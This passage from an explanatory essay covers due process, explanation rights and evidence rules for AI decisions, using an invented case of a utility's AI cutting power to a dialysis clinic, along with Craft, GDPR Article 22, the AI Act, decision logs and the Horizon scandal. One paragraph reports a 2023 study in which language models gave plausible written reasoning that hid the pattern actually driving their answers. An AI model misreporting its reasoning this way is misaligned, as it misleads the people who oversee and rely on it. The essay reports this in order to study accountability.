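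Gaube and colleagues also warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control, a problem that also affects how blame is assigned. They recommend several layers of oversight. One person watches individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns over days or weeks and correct the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. In the invented utility, the second layer would include whoever compares the register with the health authority's list each month, since that person has no ten-minute deadline.

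## Letting affected people and firms object

In the invented case, the clinic's staff were best placed to spot the gap in the register. They knew their dialysis machines needed power, but the utility had never asked them, and they couldn't check whether the clinic was on its list. Procedural rights can bring such knowledge into a decision. They also give people who lose out some reason to accept the result, or at least an orderly way to fight it.

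| Right | What it does for accuracy | What it does for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People with better information learn that they should offer it | People can prepare for a loss |
| Reasons | The person affected can see which fact was wrong | The decision-maker has to justify the loss to whoever bears it |
| A chance to answer | The decision-maker hears facts that are missing from the file | The person takes part in the decision |
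| An impartial reviewer | Someone with no stake in the first decision looks at it again | Nobody judges their own mistake |
| A decision in time | A correction arrives while it can still prevent harm | People don't bear a wrongful loss while they wait |
| A remedy | Paying for mistakes gives the decision-maker a reason not to repeat them | The person gets back whatever anyone can give back |

The rights depend on one another. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski's remark that someone with a right to correction needs to see errors. A clinic that gets notice of an outage without reasons can't tell that an entry missing from the register caused it. And the clinic gets no remedy if it complains to an employee who can't change the register.

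Even an accurate decision may also need to be justified. Suppose the AI picks the same feeder to disconnect in ten consecutive shortages, following the utility's rules each time. A hearing would find no error, but the residents could reasonably ask someone to justify the rules.

### A billing dispute in Memphis

Utilities disconnected people by mistake long before they used AI, and American courts have settled some of what utilities owe their customers. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Willie and Mary Craft had moved into a former duplex that still had two sets of gas and electric meters. They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but the work was faulty, and the city-owned utility kept sending them two bills. It disconnected them five times for non-payment. Mary Craft missed work several times to visit the utility's offices,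 but never got a satisfactory explanation or learned whom she could appeal to.

The utility had staff who could settle disputes, and it handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973. But its secretary-treasurer conceded that it had never sent customers a description of the process. The final notice contained only a payment deadline and a threat of disconnection.

The Court held, by six votes to three, that the utility had violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law. Tennessee law allowed utilities to disconnect customers only for good cause, so the Court treated continued service as property. Before disconnecting a customer, the utility had to explain how to dispute the bill, including where, when and with whom, and let the customer take the complaint to an employee authorized to correct mistakes.

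The Court in *Craft* found that an informal meeting was enough. The Crafts had also asked for an impartial decision-maker, a chance to rebut the utility's records and a written decision, but the Court didn't decide whether customers were entitled to these. *Craft* is therefore good authority for requiring notice and a timely chance to answer, but much weaker for requiring reasons or an impartial reviewer.

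The Court thought the risk of error was significant, partly because utilities had to rely on computers. It cited an earlier case in which 16% of the complaints that New York's utility regulator investigated ended with an adjustment in the customer's favour. That figure is a share of complaints, not of all bills, so it doesn't show how often bills were wrong.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought that a homeowner hardly needed to be told how to complain about a bill. The utility disconnected about 2,000 customers a month, and the trial record showed no harm to anyone's health. He also thought that the threat of damages already made the utility careful, and that judges had no special ability to weigh the cost of thousands of billing conferences. The majority replied that few people would hire a lawyer over the small sums in dispute, and that a court order might come too late.

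The utility seems to have adapted. In *Termination Procedures and the Due Process Clause* (1980), Graves, the lawyer who had argued the utility's side, set out the notices and procedures that Memphis used after the ruling, and his publisher recommended them to other municipal utilities. MTAS's *Notice to tenants required before city water shut-off* (1994) reported that a federal appeals court had required notice to tenants too, since without it they couldn't sue their landlord before the water went off. The clinic's patients are in a similar position, because they depend on the supply without being the utility's customers.

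*Craft* has two limits. It applies only to public bodies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court had already held that a privately owned utility doesn't act for the state merely because the state regulates it heavily, so customers of private utilities have to rely on statutes, regulators' rules and their contracts. *Craft* also concerned deliberate disconnection for non-payment. Utilities' terms of service usually reserve a right to interrupt supply in an emergency, so a court might well decide that customers have no property right to power during a shortage.

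### How much process, and when

The Court took its test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, a court weighs three factors:

1. The private interest that the official action affects.
2. The risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards.
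3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the Court considered it sufficient that a person who won at a later hearing received all the missed payments, according to *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case. The Crafts won under the same test because a later ruling cannot make up for a week without heating. The Court called the loss of an essential service for any appreciable time "a uniquely final deprivation".

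The test resembles a cost-benefit calculation, in which a safeguard is worth having if:

errors prevented × harm per error > cost of the safeguard

Suppose that the invented utility could spend $20,000 a year on asking organisations to confirm their entries in the register. By the earlier figures, the AI makes one wrong selection in 1,000, half of these come from the register, and a good second source would expose 80% of the omissions. With ten shortages a year and 40 selections in each:

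400 × 1/1,000 × 50% × 80% = 0.16 wrong selections prevented a year

$20,000 ÷ 0.16 = $125,000 for each one prevented

With only one shortage a year, the cost rises to $1.25 million. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on the harm a wrong selection would cause. Spending that much would be a poor way to save a pharmacy's stock, but it is probably reasonable if patients could die.

Judges don't usually put figures on the factors, and the calculation leaves out the dignity of the person affected. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, made this objection soon after *Mathews*, arguing that the Court had treated procedure as a way of avoiding errors. A utility that followed the calculation strictly would never explain a correct decision, because the explanation would prevent no error.

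Officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy food that its inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue later if they were wrong. In *Craft*, the Court said officials may also act first when the loss is unlikely to be serious and the procedure is already reliable, but it found that disconnection met neither condition.

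Load shedding fits the rule on urgency, since a utility that stopped to hear objections might black out the whole region. But urgency excuses a utility only from steps it has no time to take. It would not excuse the hypothetical utility for failing to check its register, because the utility had several years to do that, even though it had only ten minutes to choose the feeders.

### Before, during and after the shortage

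The clinic's objection is easiest to deal with before anything has gone wrong. Once a year, the utility could tell every business customer whether its site is on the register and how to dispute that. The notice would have to go to unlisted sites too, or it would miss the clinic. An employee with authority to change the register would decide each claim and explain any refusal, and someone who doesn't manage the register would hear appeals. Households with medical equipment would need the same notice, because the utility probably can't identify them from its billing records.

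A clinic that loses power during a shortage needs a phone number that reaches someone who can get its power back. Restoring the clinic's feeder means disconnecting another, so the utility should choose in advance a few feeders that could be disconnected instead, and the person who takes the call needs authority to request the swap directly from the control room.

Callers also have to be able to get through. If each of the 40 feeders serves 1,000 customers and 1% of them call, the utility gets 400 calls. At three minutes a call, that is 20 hours of work, or two hours for a team of ten. A clinic at the end of the queue could wait longer than its patients can safely go without treatment. A separate number for medical and safety emergencies would help, if the clinic had it before the power cut.

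When an objection moves a power cut to another feeder, the people on that feeder get no chance to object. They lose power because someone else made a convincing case, and nobody checked whether any of them was on a ventilator. The swap therefore needs the same checks as the original plan, even if they take only a minute.

Afterwards, the clinic should get an explanation, a chance to answer it and a review by someone who had no part in the decision. Compensation can cover spoiled medicines and the cost of moving patients to a hospital, but it can't undo a permanent injury, so a later hearing is worth much less to the clinic than it was to Eldridge. The review is still useful to others, because whoever finds that the register left out the clinic can look for other dialysis clinics it omits.

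### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

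In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for companies to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign off on the computer's result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced a score for a loan applicant, and a bank then refused the loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. But a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

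By the same reasoning, if an operator accepts nearly every feeder plan after a few seconds per feeder, a court could find that the AI's selection was the decision.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what a person can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, adds that her credit score was good. The Court held that the credit agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Telling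 her how far different data would have changed the result could be more useful.

If the agency believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

An explanation of this kind would have helped the clinic. The utility could have said, "We disconnected your feeder because our register lists no protected site on it. If the register had included you, we would have left it on." That would have exposed the error without revealing source code or a map of the network.

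It is doubtful whether the GDPR entitles anyone to those two sentences. The regulation protects living people, so a clinic run as a company can't rely on it. A patient can, but only if the AI processed her personal data, and a program that ranks feeders by load and protected sites may not have used any. If the register lists the home addresses of people on ventilators, those people have a reasonable argument. Someone the utility left off the register has a weaker one, even though the omission harmed her. She might still argue that her meter readings or account details were used in the selection.

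### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package meant to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was giving up Article 22's structure, a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have shared some of this concern. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise text no longer contained the change.

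A second compromise followed in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the text, describes it as preserving both the prohibition and the individual's right, as several governments had demanded. The compromise added one clarification in a recital: a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would make the contract exception easier to use, and an energy supplier might rely on it when deciding whether to accept a customer.

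The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions adopt a final text.

### Why Article 86 doesn't help the clinic

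Article 86 of the EU's AI Act created a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

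But Article 86 excludes systems listed under point 2 of the annex, which covers critical infrastructure. This year's amendments to the Act did not change the exclusion. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text consolidated as of 27 July 2026, still includes it.

It is uncertain whether the feeder AI is a safety component, but it makes no difference here. If it is one, the exclusion applies. If it isn't, the AI isn't high-risk under point 2, and Article 86 doesn't cover it unless it falls under another heading of Annex III. The Act therefore lets a person demand an explanation if she is refused a loan because of an AI credit score, but not if her dialysis machine loses power because of the feeder AI.

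Neither the article nor recital 171, which introduces the right, explains the exclusion. Lawmakers made the same exception in Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. Two possible reasons, both guesses, are that lawmakers pictured safety components as equipment monitors that make no decisions about individuals, and that they worried explanations would help attackers. The first reason makes sense for a water-pressure sensor but not for software that decides which neighbourhoods lose power.

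The clinic would still have some options. The exclusion doesn't affect GDPR rights, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. National law or an electricity regulator could require reasons. The law firm Steptoe also notes that under Article 85, any person or company with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

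BEUC wants people to get an explanation first and then complain if it suggests a breach. It argues that a right to complain is ineffective without information to act on. Infrastructure customers have only the right to complain, so the clinic would have to allege a breach without knowing how the utility had used the AI.

### The case for a right to contest

Legal scholars had argued for such rights well before the AI Act. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron examined American agencies that used software to administer public benefits. Programmers sometimes changed legal rules when they translated them into code. In Colorado, they entered some 900 incorrect rules into one benefits system, and nobody had debated or voted on any of them. Affected people often got no meaningful notice, and the officials who heard their appeals tended to trust the computer.

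Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's output. She also wanted agencies to test their software and invite public comment on the rules inside it. Her most useful argument here is that a court should count the benefit to everyone whom a correction would help, because a faulty program makes the same mistake in every similar case. This matters because *Mathews* seems to count against an expensive investigation of one person's complaint.

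In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban observed that American proposals for regulating AI mostly concerned advance, system-wide controls. They argued that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process but adapted to AI. They sorted possible designs by whether the law sets a precise rule or a flexible standard, and whether it guarantees only a procedure or also some substantive right. In the invented case, the four combinations might look like this:

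| | Procedure only | Procedure and substance |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | The utility must answer a complaint about the register within ten working days | It must also add any site that provides dialysis |
| Flexible standard | The utility must offer a suitable way to complain | It must also protect any site where an outage would cause unreasonable harm |

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly sets a flexible procedural standard. It entitles people to contest a decision but doesn't specify how, or on what grounds they should win. A utility could comply by opening a complaints inbox and rejecting every complaint. The precise rule with a substantive right looks better for something as definite as an entry in a register, because the clinic could show in minutes that it met the condition.

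### Cost, delay, secrecy and strategic complaints

Stevens's worry about cost is serious, and AI could raise costs further by increasing the number of decisions open to challenge. However, the majority in *Craft* required a meeting only for customers who complained. A utility that corrects its register once also avoids reviewing the same mistake after every shortage, which is Citron's point on a smaller scale.

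A hearing during the ten minutes would cause too much delay, but one could be held at another time. In Memphis, at least 30 days passed between the bill and the disconnection, so the Court doubted that an informal meeting would delay payment much. There is even more time to settle a dispute over the register, because it can start months before anyone needs the answer.

Secrecy is harder to resolve because a published list of protected feeders would show an attacker which lines supply hospitals, gas facilities and military sites. The utility can avoid most of this danger by publishing the categories and their ranking while telling each customer only about its own site. If a dispute requires more, an authority or court could examine the confidential material and decide what to disclose, following the approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. That ruling dealt with trade secrets and other people's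 data, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat security secrets, but it suggests that a utility shouldn't be the only judge of its own need for secrecy.

People will also complain strategically. A shopping centre has an obvious interest in claiming that it shelters the vulnerable, and every successful claim moves the outages elsewhere. If all 400 feeders are eligible, each can expect to lose power in one shortage out of ten:

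40 ÷ 400 = 10%

If claims remove 200 feeders from the pool, the remaining feeders lose power in 20% of shortages. Removing 300 raises that to 40%. The people left in the pool would tend to be those who didn't know how to apply. The utility therefore needs to require evidence for each claim, set an expiry date for protection unless the site renews it, and penalize lying.

European governments are considering a related safeguard for requests about personal data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's position would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Putting the burden on the organisation is sensible because a utility could otherwise dismiss a persistent complainant such as Mary Craft as a nuisance.

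### Decisions that affect everyone at once

Individual hearings work badly for the ranking itself. The 40 disconnected feeders serve 40,000 customers by the figures above. A 15-minute hearing for each customer would take 10,000 hours, or more than six years for one officer who works 1,600 hours a year. The people on the other 360 feeders would deserve a hearing too, because each successful objection would move an outage to one of those feeders.

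American law has long treated the two kinds of dispute differently. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners the city had charged individually for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it did not require one when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The Court thought it impractical to give everyone a direct voice in a general rule, and expected people to protect themselves through their power over those who made it. The clinic's missing entry resembles the paving charge because it concerns one site and a fact the owner can prove, while an argument that dialysis should outrank gas supply is closer to the valuation increase because it concerns everyone.

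Public rule-making gives people some of that influence without separate hearings. The utility or its regulator publishes a draft ranking, with its reasons and an estimate of how often each district would lose power. Anyone can object, and the body has to answer the main objections before it adopts the rule. Some rules also make individual proof unnecessary. By the mid-1980s, several American states had prohibited energy utilities from disconnecting poor households during winter months or in very cold weather. In Maryland, a temperature below freezing was enough to prevent disconnection.

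Comment procedures tend to attract organised groups with money and time. Many American states therefore fund a consumer advocate, an office that represents utility customers before the regulator. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Craft*, Wisconsin's highest court held as early as 1874 that the state's attorney general could seek an injunction against a utility, because private people were unlikely to sue over small wrongs.

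An advocate has a fairly simple job in a price dispute, since most customers want lower bills. In load shedding, customers' interests conflict, because sparing the north of the city means more outages in the south. An advocate can more easily demand things nearly everyone would accept, such as an accurate register, regular rotation and published outage figures.

People can also complain together. The Crafts tried to sue on behalf of other customers, but the trial court refused to allow a class action, and by the end they were the only plaintiffs left. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can bring representative actions, including for breaches of the AI Act. These actions protect consumers, so they could help the clinic's patients but probably not the clinic as a business. In Britain, certain consumer bodies can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the authority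 must publish a response within 90 days.

Joint complaints can reveal patterns that no single customer could detect. Suppose the AI chose its 40 feeders at random in each of ten shortages. Any one feeder would have about a 1 in 600 chance of losing power five times or more, so its residents might suspect bias. But among 400 feeders, there is a roughly even chance that this would happen to at least one. Six or more outages would be much more surprising, since the expected number of such feeders in the whole network is only 0.06. To compare her own outages with the rest of the network, a resident and her neighbours would need the record for all 400 feeders, which only the utility has.

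## Recording and judging the evidence

The residents who suspect bias and the clinic that lost power both need records that only the utility has. The utility could probably show them a log recording that the AI produced a plan at 18:02, the operator accepted it at 18:05 and 40 breakers had opened by 18:09. But nobody could work out from that log why the AI chose the clinic's feeder, or whether the operator had a real chance to stop the plan.

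### What a decision record must hold

A decision record is the stored inputs, software version, output, checks and human actions that belong to one decision. It is good enough if a stranger can use it to reconstruct what happened. For the invented evening, the utility would need to store at least this:

| What to store | In the invented case | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The order to shed 100 MW, the load on each feeder, and the register of protected sites as it stood that evening | Whether the clinic was on the register |
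| Model and rule versions | The exact version of the AI, and the priority rules then in force, with the name of whoever approved them | Whether anything had changed since the utility last tested the system |
| Output and stated confidence | The 40 chosen feeders, and the score the AI gave to each of the 400 | How close the clinic's feeder came to staying on |
| Checks run | The result of each check, with its version and the data it read | Whether the checker relied on the same register |
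| What the operator saw | A copy of her screen, including any warnings | Whether she could have noticed the problem |
| Options open at that moment | The minutes left, and whether the rotation list was ready | Whether she could realistically have refused |
| Action taken | Her approval, with the time and a short reason | What she did, and why |

The clinic needs the old copy of the register more than any other item, and that copy is also the easiest to lose. Once the clinic complains, somebody will add it to the register. If that correction overwrites the old version, the utility will have destroyed the proof that it had left the clinic off.

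*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission platform, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri thinks many organisations could show six months later that the override happened, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw, which version of the model was running or whether intervention was possible at that moment. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only while the decision is happening, so a system that doesn't record them then can't recover them later. Both are practitioners' opinions, and no survey supports Phiri's "far fewer", though Priem's point hardly depends on survey evidence.

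Another participant, Remy Wehrung, expected companies to leave such recording to AI agents. Mototsugu Shiraki answered that an agent can confirm a review took place but can't supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them. Many control rooms already record voices, so the operator could say her reason aloud.

With the inputs and the exact software, an expert can run the decision again. The first run should produce the same 40 feeders, which is a good sign that the record is complete. She then adds the clinic to the register and repeats the run. If the AI no longer picks the clinic's feeder, the missing entry caused the outage; otherwise, the clinic has to look for another cause. This works only if the old version of the software still exists, so a utility that rents its AI needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep it. If the model has a random element, the record must also include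 the random numbers it used.

### Protecting and keeping the log

The utility keeps the records that could be used as evidence against it, so outsiders need some assurance that nobody has edited them. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any file into a short code, and changing even one digit of the file produces a different code. Each new log entry includes the previous entry's code, and the software then computes a code for the whole entry, including that earlier code. If someone later altered the entry for 18:05, its code would no longer match the copy in the next entry.

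*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a ledger of this kind for institutional decisions, such as patients' appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. The software writes each step to the ledger as part of its work, so nobody has to piece together an account from scattered logs. Seck's 11-case test measured how often the system was right and whether it sent doubtful cases to a person. It doesn't show that an outsider could reconstruct a decision from the ledger.

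A hash chain is weaker when one organisation controls all of it, because that organisation can alter an entry and recompute every later code. The utility could deal with this by sending the latest code to its regulator each evening. The code reveals nothing about the network, and if anyone later edited that day's entries, the recomputed code wouldn't match the regulator's copy. Even then, the chain proves only that the entries haven't changed, not that they were true, so it wouldn't reveal that the clinic was missing from the register.

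Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor performance. The Act lists minimum contents for these logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Other systems must record whatever events are relevant to those purposes, so a utility and its regulator could easily disagree about whether the log must include what the operator's screen showed.

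Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Like the Act's other duties for infrastructure, these start in December 2027, but they might not apply to the feeder AI.

Six months is a short time to keep logs. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A utility that deleted its logs after six months would often delete them before anyone sued. It would be safer to keep them for as long as people can bring claims, and to stop all deletion once somebody complains. Privacy is a reason to keep less, because the register may list the home addresses of people on ventilators. The utility would therefore have to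 limit who can open old copies.

### Explanations written afterwards

When the clinic complains, someone at the utility may ask the AI why it chose that feeder. If the system includes a language model, it will probably give a fluent answer. But the model writes that answer afresh from the question and any records it receives, and the answer may have little to do with the computation that produced the plan. Seck argues that an institution needs a record of the reasoning as it occurred, and that a summary written later cannot replace it.

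The reasoning a model writes while making a decision can also mislead. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models shifted towards A on new questions, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. A utility should store a model's written reasoning as part of its output, but a tribunal shouldn't accept it as proof of what caused the decision. Rerunning the decision with one input changed gives much better evidence.

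People also tend to change their account of why they made a decision once they know how it turned out, so the operator's note is most useful as evidence if she made it before anyone knew about the clinic.

### Who has to prove what

Even a good record leaves some doubt, so a tribunal needs rules for deciding despite it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before the tribunal accepts a fact. In most civil cases in Britain and the United States, the fact must be more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

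The person who complains normally has the burden of proof, so if a civil court found the clinic's account and the utility's equally likely, the clinic would lose. Without this rule, anyone could force a company to disprove any accusation. But the rule depends on the person who complains being able to get the evidence. The clinic can prove that its machines stopped, but not what was in the register, which version of the AI was running or what the operator saw.

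A fairer arrangement would split the burden of proof between the clinic and the utility. The clinic would first have to show that it lost power, that its patients depended on the supply and that the utility's policy was to spare such sites. The utility would then have to produce the decision record and prove that it had followed its approved rules using accurate data. If part of the record was missing without a good reason, the tribunal would assume that this part would have helped the clinic.

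The utility can fairly object that it might have to pay for a correct decision because a disk failed. That will occasionally happen, but the utility can keep a second copy of its logs and the clinic can do nothing about them, so the utility seems better placed to bear the risk of a gap. The objection is stronger if the case is about punishing someone. A utility that accused its operator of negligence would also hold the logs, so it would be wrong to make her prove that the software was at fault.

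### The Post Office Horizon case

In Britain, hundreds of people had to do roughly that. Horizon was accounting software, not AI. It followed rules that programmers had written and did not learn from data. The case is relevant because of how courts treated a computer's output, and an AI's output is usually harder to check than Horizon's was.

In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, software supplied by the British subsidiary of the Japanese company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. Sub-postmasters, mostly self-employed, ran many branches under contract. If a branch had less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. It could also bring private prosecutions, so the same organisation used the software, claimed the loss, investigated it and took the suspect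 to court.

The law on computer evidence changed at almost the same time. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced document out of evidence unless someone showed that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have presumed since 2000 that a computer was operating correctly. If someone can show that it may not have been, whoever relies on its evidence must prove that it was.

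The Post Office argued for this change when the Law Commission consulted on it, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The Post Office began its Horizon prosecutions in 2000.

In a typical case, the prosecution presented Horizon's figure for the shortfall, and the court presumed that the system had worked. The sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to displace that presumption, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu had the technical records. The prosecution still had to prove theft or false accounting beyond reasonable doubt, but once the court accepted that money was missing, the person in charge of the branch was the obvious suspect. Some people pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed off figures they couldn't explain.

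Much the same happened in civil cases. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong, and he lost. The Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

The defendants lacked evidence that was disclosed later, including notes of a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff about a fault that had affected about 60 branches. The fault could make a branch's screen show that its accounts balanced while the central records showed a loss or a gain. According to the notes, it might affect court cases in which sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's data. Solicitors Journal reports that evidence to the public inquiry showed the Post Office knew of faults that a sub-postmaster couldn't have seen, and did not disclose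 them to the people it prosecuted. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified about Horizon's reliability had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The defendants did not see that advice until 2020.

This is also why critics think the Law Commission got the presumption wrong. The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, says the commission assumed that operators cause most computer errors or can see them. Operators did not cause the 2010 fault and could not see it.

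The sub-postmasters won by suing as a group. In 2019 the High Court ruled for Alan Bates and 554 others, and found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money resisting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest with a single act in 2024.

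Solicitors Journal counts more than 700 wrongful convictions between 2000 and 2015, while Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) gives more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The totals probably differ partly because other bodies also prosecuted sub-postmasters. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions brought about 100 cases over benefit fraud, with help from the Post Office, and had not finished reviewing them in July.

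The presumption made it much easier to hide Horizon's faults. A prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would have had to call a witness who could answer questions about it, but under the presumption the prosecutor could stay silent until the accused found a fault by herself. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames what happened on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. Section 69 might not have prevented that either, because in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working properly, and a witness from Fujitsu would presumably have been more convincing.

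The reform has stalled, so the presumption remains in force. In a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the ministry suggested changing the rule for evidence that software generates, including AI, but not for text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. It worried that requiring proof for every device would slow down prosecutions. The government that issued the call left office in 2026, and in September the ministry was still promising on its page a summary of responses "in due course".

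Restoring the old rule might not be enough for AI. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) called both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police and prosecutors now use models that output only probabilities. PROBabLE Futures' summary mentions systems that identify suspects and predict risk. Such a model can work exactly as its developers intended and still be wrong in the case before the court, so proof that it was "operating properly" would establish very little.

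The ministry's review covers only criminal cases, so it wouldn't help the clinic. Computer Weekly quoted one respondent urging the government to consider similar safeguards for civil cases, along with regular review and disclosure of how well each system performs.

### America's proposed Rule 707

American judges have been working on a gap in their rules for AI evidence. When an expert testifies in federal court, Rule 702 requires the side that calls her to show that her opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It is unclear whether the rule covers AI output presented without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

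The invented utility could use the same gap by sending an office manager to court with a printout showing that the second model had found no problem with the feeder plan. The manager could swear that the printout was genuine without knowing whether the model was any good.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated" evidence that a court would treat as expert testimony if a person gave it. The judiciary's rules committee approved a draft for public comment in June 2025, and many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, trial lawyers feared the rule would jeopardize evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only wealthy litigants could afford the necessary experts.

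In a May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) set out a narrower draft that covers only AI. The side offering the evidence would have to give notice and ordinarily have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how an AI reached its result, the court should usually find its reliability unproven, although an expert could overcome this by showing how the developers trained it and that its error rate is low. This is close to Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's argument for relying on validation.

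The draft has not advanced since. The committee decided not to publish it and asked to hear from technical experts first. On 15 October those experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Even if they revive it, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to a May calculation in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

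A rule like this would also create a conflict with vendors. Proving reliability means revealing error rates, validation studies and the make-up of the training data, and National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many vendors are reluctant to expose their methods. A utility should negotiate disclosure when it buys the system, because a vendor has little reason to agree to it after something has gone wrong.

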